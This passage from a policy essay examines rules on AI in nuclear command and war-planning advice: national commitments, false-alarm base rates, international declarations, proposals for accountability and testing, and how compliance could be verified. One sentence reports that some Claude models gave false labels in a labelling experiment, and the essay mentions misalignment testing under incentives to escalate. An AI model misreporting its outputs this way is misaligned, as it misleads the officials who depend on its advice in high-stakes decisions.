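American commitments on AI cover different steps in a nuclear decision. The defence authorisation act for 2025 makes it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's decision. The Senate committee's bill would also cover the decision itself, barring AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It does not include the ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

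Earlier promises also covered advice to decision-makers. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions. Britain and France joined the United States in a similar commitment that year. In October 2024, a framework issued alongside Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 forbade agencies to remove the human from those actions. It also forbade them to circulate intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without warning readers.

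Trump's memorandum rescinded Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance", which presumably includes that framework. It also ordered new rules and a classified annex within 90 days. The old ban no longer appears to be in force, but a similar one may exist in secret.

Other nuclear states have taken different positions. Russia inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system designed to let a small crew order a launch after an attack had destroyed the country's leadership. A 2022 North Korean law provides for an "automatic" nuclear strike if an enemy endangers the command of its nuclear forces. The law does not mention AI, but it conflicts with any promise that a person will make each decision. India and Pakistan give the decision to use nuclear weapons to bodies headed by their prime ministers, but this doesn't settle what software may inform those bodies. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons,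 so it has made no public promise about who controls them.

In late 2025 more than 100 states in the UN General Assembly supported a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control. The United States and Russia voted against it.

### What human control leaves open

In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve many more missiles. If he had believed the report, and his superiors had then launched a counterattack, humans would still have made every decision.

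A leader can keep full control and misunderstand what a warning means. Suppose an AI warning system detects every real attack and gives a false alarm on one night in 10,000. If the chance of an attack on any given night is 1 in 100,000, the chance that an alarm is real is

0.00001 / (0.00001 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.09

Officials could truthfully tell the president that the system is right on 99.99% of nights, yet about ten out of eleven alarms would be false.

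The United States looks for confirmation from a second type of sensor, such as ground radar after a satellite warning. If the second sensor is equally accurate and its mistakes are independent, a second alarm raises the probability that an attack is real from 9% to 99.9%. But if the same AI model interprets both sensors and makes the same mistake with each, the probability stays at 9%. In both cases, the president has the same authority and sees the same two alarms.

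An analyst who glances at the model's conclusion and passes it on would still satisfy the 2022 promises to keep a human involved in informing the president. A stricter rule would require at least one assessment that does not depend on the model, and require that the president be told which one it is.

### International declarations

Several non-binding declarations cover military AI more broadly, and support for them varies.

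| Declaration | States supporting it | Major powers absent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Political Declaration led by the United States, 2023 | 58 by November 2024 | China, Russia |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul summit, September 2024 | About 60 | China, Russia |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña summit, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 attending | United States, China, Russia |

The American-led declaration addresses AI advice most directly. Its description of military AI includes decision support systems for defence leaders at all levels, and it calls on states to train users to reduce automation bias, though each state decides what training is enough. A draft from February 2023 also called for human control over actions critical to informing nuclear decisions, but the United States dropped that sentence before other countries signed. The Seoul document later included the idea.

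The summits had different texts and guests, so the lower number at A Coruña does not necessarily mean that governments care less. The American absence matters more, because the United States had backed both earlier documents and uses military AI more openly than any other country.

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI, with Russia and North Korea voting against. States have discussed lethal autonomous weapons for more than a decade under a treaty on conventional weapons. The United Nations hoped for a binding agreement by 2026, but Just Security reports that the talks have fallen short, partly because governments disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. Even a treaty on such weapons would probably not cover AI systems that only give advice.

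### Advice to presidents and ministers

No law seems to specifically govern AI advice to a head of government about war. Some general rules on AI come close, but they exempt national security. American guidance for civilian agencies (M-25-21) classifies AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. This includes AI that only gives advice, and the guidance requires testing, monitoring and human oversight. A benefits office that relied on an AI recommendation could therefore face stricter published rules than a staff planning a war. Under Trump's memorandum, the new national security rules are to be as consistent with this guidance as is appropriate, which could narrow the difference.

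The European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to stay aware of automation bias. But the act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

Older rules on intelligence analysis may be more useful. American analysts must describe their sources, explain their uncertainty and consider alternatives, whether or not an AI model helped write an analysis. Those standards bind the intelligence agencies, so they would not stop a president from asking a chatbot directly, as Sweden's prime minister did. Rules against this would be hard to enforce and could keep a leader from getting a useful second opinion.

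### The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's proposals

In a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose extending Directive 3000.09 to decision support systems. One named person in the chain of command would be accountable for each attack in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. Operators would have to review every such target carefully at each stage. The Pentagon would keep readable records of the model's reasoning and, as it does for new weapons, conduct a legal review of each system.

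They also recommend more research on tampering and misalignment, including tests on simulated "military ranges" that expose models to time pressure and incentives to escalate. Suppliers would have to meet common standards and declare which parts of a model's reasoning they could not interpret. Operators, commanders and technical staff would learn how these systems fail.

The accountability rules would make it easier to find out what went wrong at a place like Minab. They could also make some officers more willing to reject bad advice, although a named officer who fears blame might still think it safer to follow the machine. Maven has allowed the staff to shrink, and carefully reviewing 1,000 targets in a day would take far more people than remain, so the requirement would probably slow the attacks or become a formality.

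The proposals are less suited to decisions about starting a war. When a model estimates whether a neighbour will attack, there is no single "engagement" and no weapon for lawyers to review. The logging and testing proposals would still help if the logs covered briefings as well as targets, but a model's recorded reasoning is weaker evidence than the memo suggests.

### Who should set the limits

The Trump administration holds that elected leaders and the law, not suppliers, should decide how the armed forces use AI. Under the memorandum, agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year. A company that could switch off an AI adviser during a crisis would have power over national defence without having been elected. Limits trained into a model might also affect its advice in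 ways users do not expect, as when some Claude models gave false labels in the labelling experiment.

But "any lawful use" restrains the government only where a law applies. Hardly any law covers AI advice on going to war, so asking an untested model whether to attack a neighbour is a lawful use. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the American civil-liberties group EPIC, accuses the memorandum of "lip service" to constitutional rights. The memorandum's promises about reliability have the same weakness until someone writes down the tests a model must pass.

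Suppliers have a reasonable case for refusing to provide a system for uses they can't vouch for. Anthropic had this worry about Claude after the Venezuela raid. However, a supplier that can't see a classified network knows little about how well its model performs there, and it may have commercial reasons to be too cautious or not cautious enough. The two sides could settle part of the disagreement by having the supplier list the uses it has tested and letting the government go beyond that list if a named official records the reason and pays for further tests.

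The argument that delay helps rivals is stronger for some systems than others. The White House says competitors use AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". A navy could lose a battle by waiting months for better missile defences, but a newer AI system for advice on war offers little advantage if nobody knows how it behaves in a crisis. The Pentagon argued in 2022 that responsible AI would speed up adoption because users would trust the systems more.

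### Whether anyone could verify compliance

Nuclear arms control has often depended on things inspectors could measure. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, inspectors measured neutrons from warheads to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that AI has no equivalent test, because methods for reading a model's internal workings are not yet reliable enough to convince experts on every side. Private companies also lead AI development, and the technology can change faster than diplomats can negotiate.

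A treaty on AI advice would be especially hard to check. Suppose two neighbours agreed that no AI would estimate the chance of an attack for their leaders. Inspectors could compare a digital fingerprint of the software in a command centre with the fingerprint the government had declared. This could confirm that the declared software was installed, but not that the staff had no other model on a laptop next door. Each side would also have to let its rival inspect some of its most secret networks.

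A promise to keep humans in charge of launching nuclear weapons is easier to trust than a promise to do without AI advice. A government can require two people to carry out separate physical steps before a launch, and it has its own reasons to keep a machine from starting a nuclear war by mistake. Governments are more tempted to break a promise to do without AI advice, because each side may think a better adviser would give it an advantage.

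For this reason, confidence-building measures look more realistic than a ban. States can exchange information about their policies and tests, and warn one another about exercises that an AI system might mistake for preparations to attack. According to the paper, such measures reduce risk through openness and cooperation, and don't require limits that both sides can verify. A government could still lie about its policy, but even an imperfect exchange might help a rival recognise a false alarm.

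Checking compliance within one country is much more practical. Congress's auditors counted empty posts and established that a council had stopped meeting. With access to classified logs, they could also find out which model wrote a briefing, whether staff recorded a judgement beforehand and how often they rejected the model's advice. They would have more trouble showing that a leader had thought independently.
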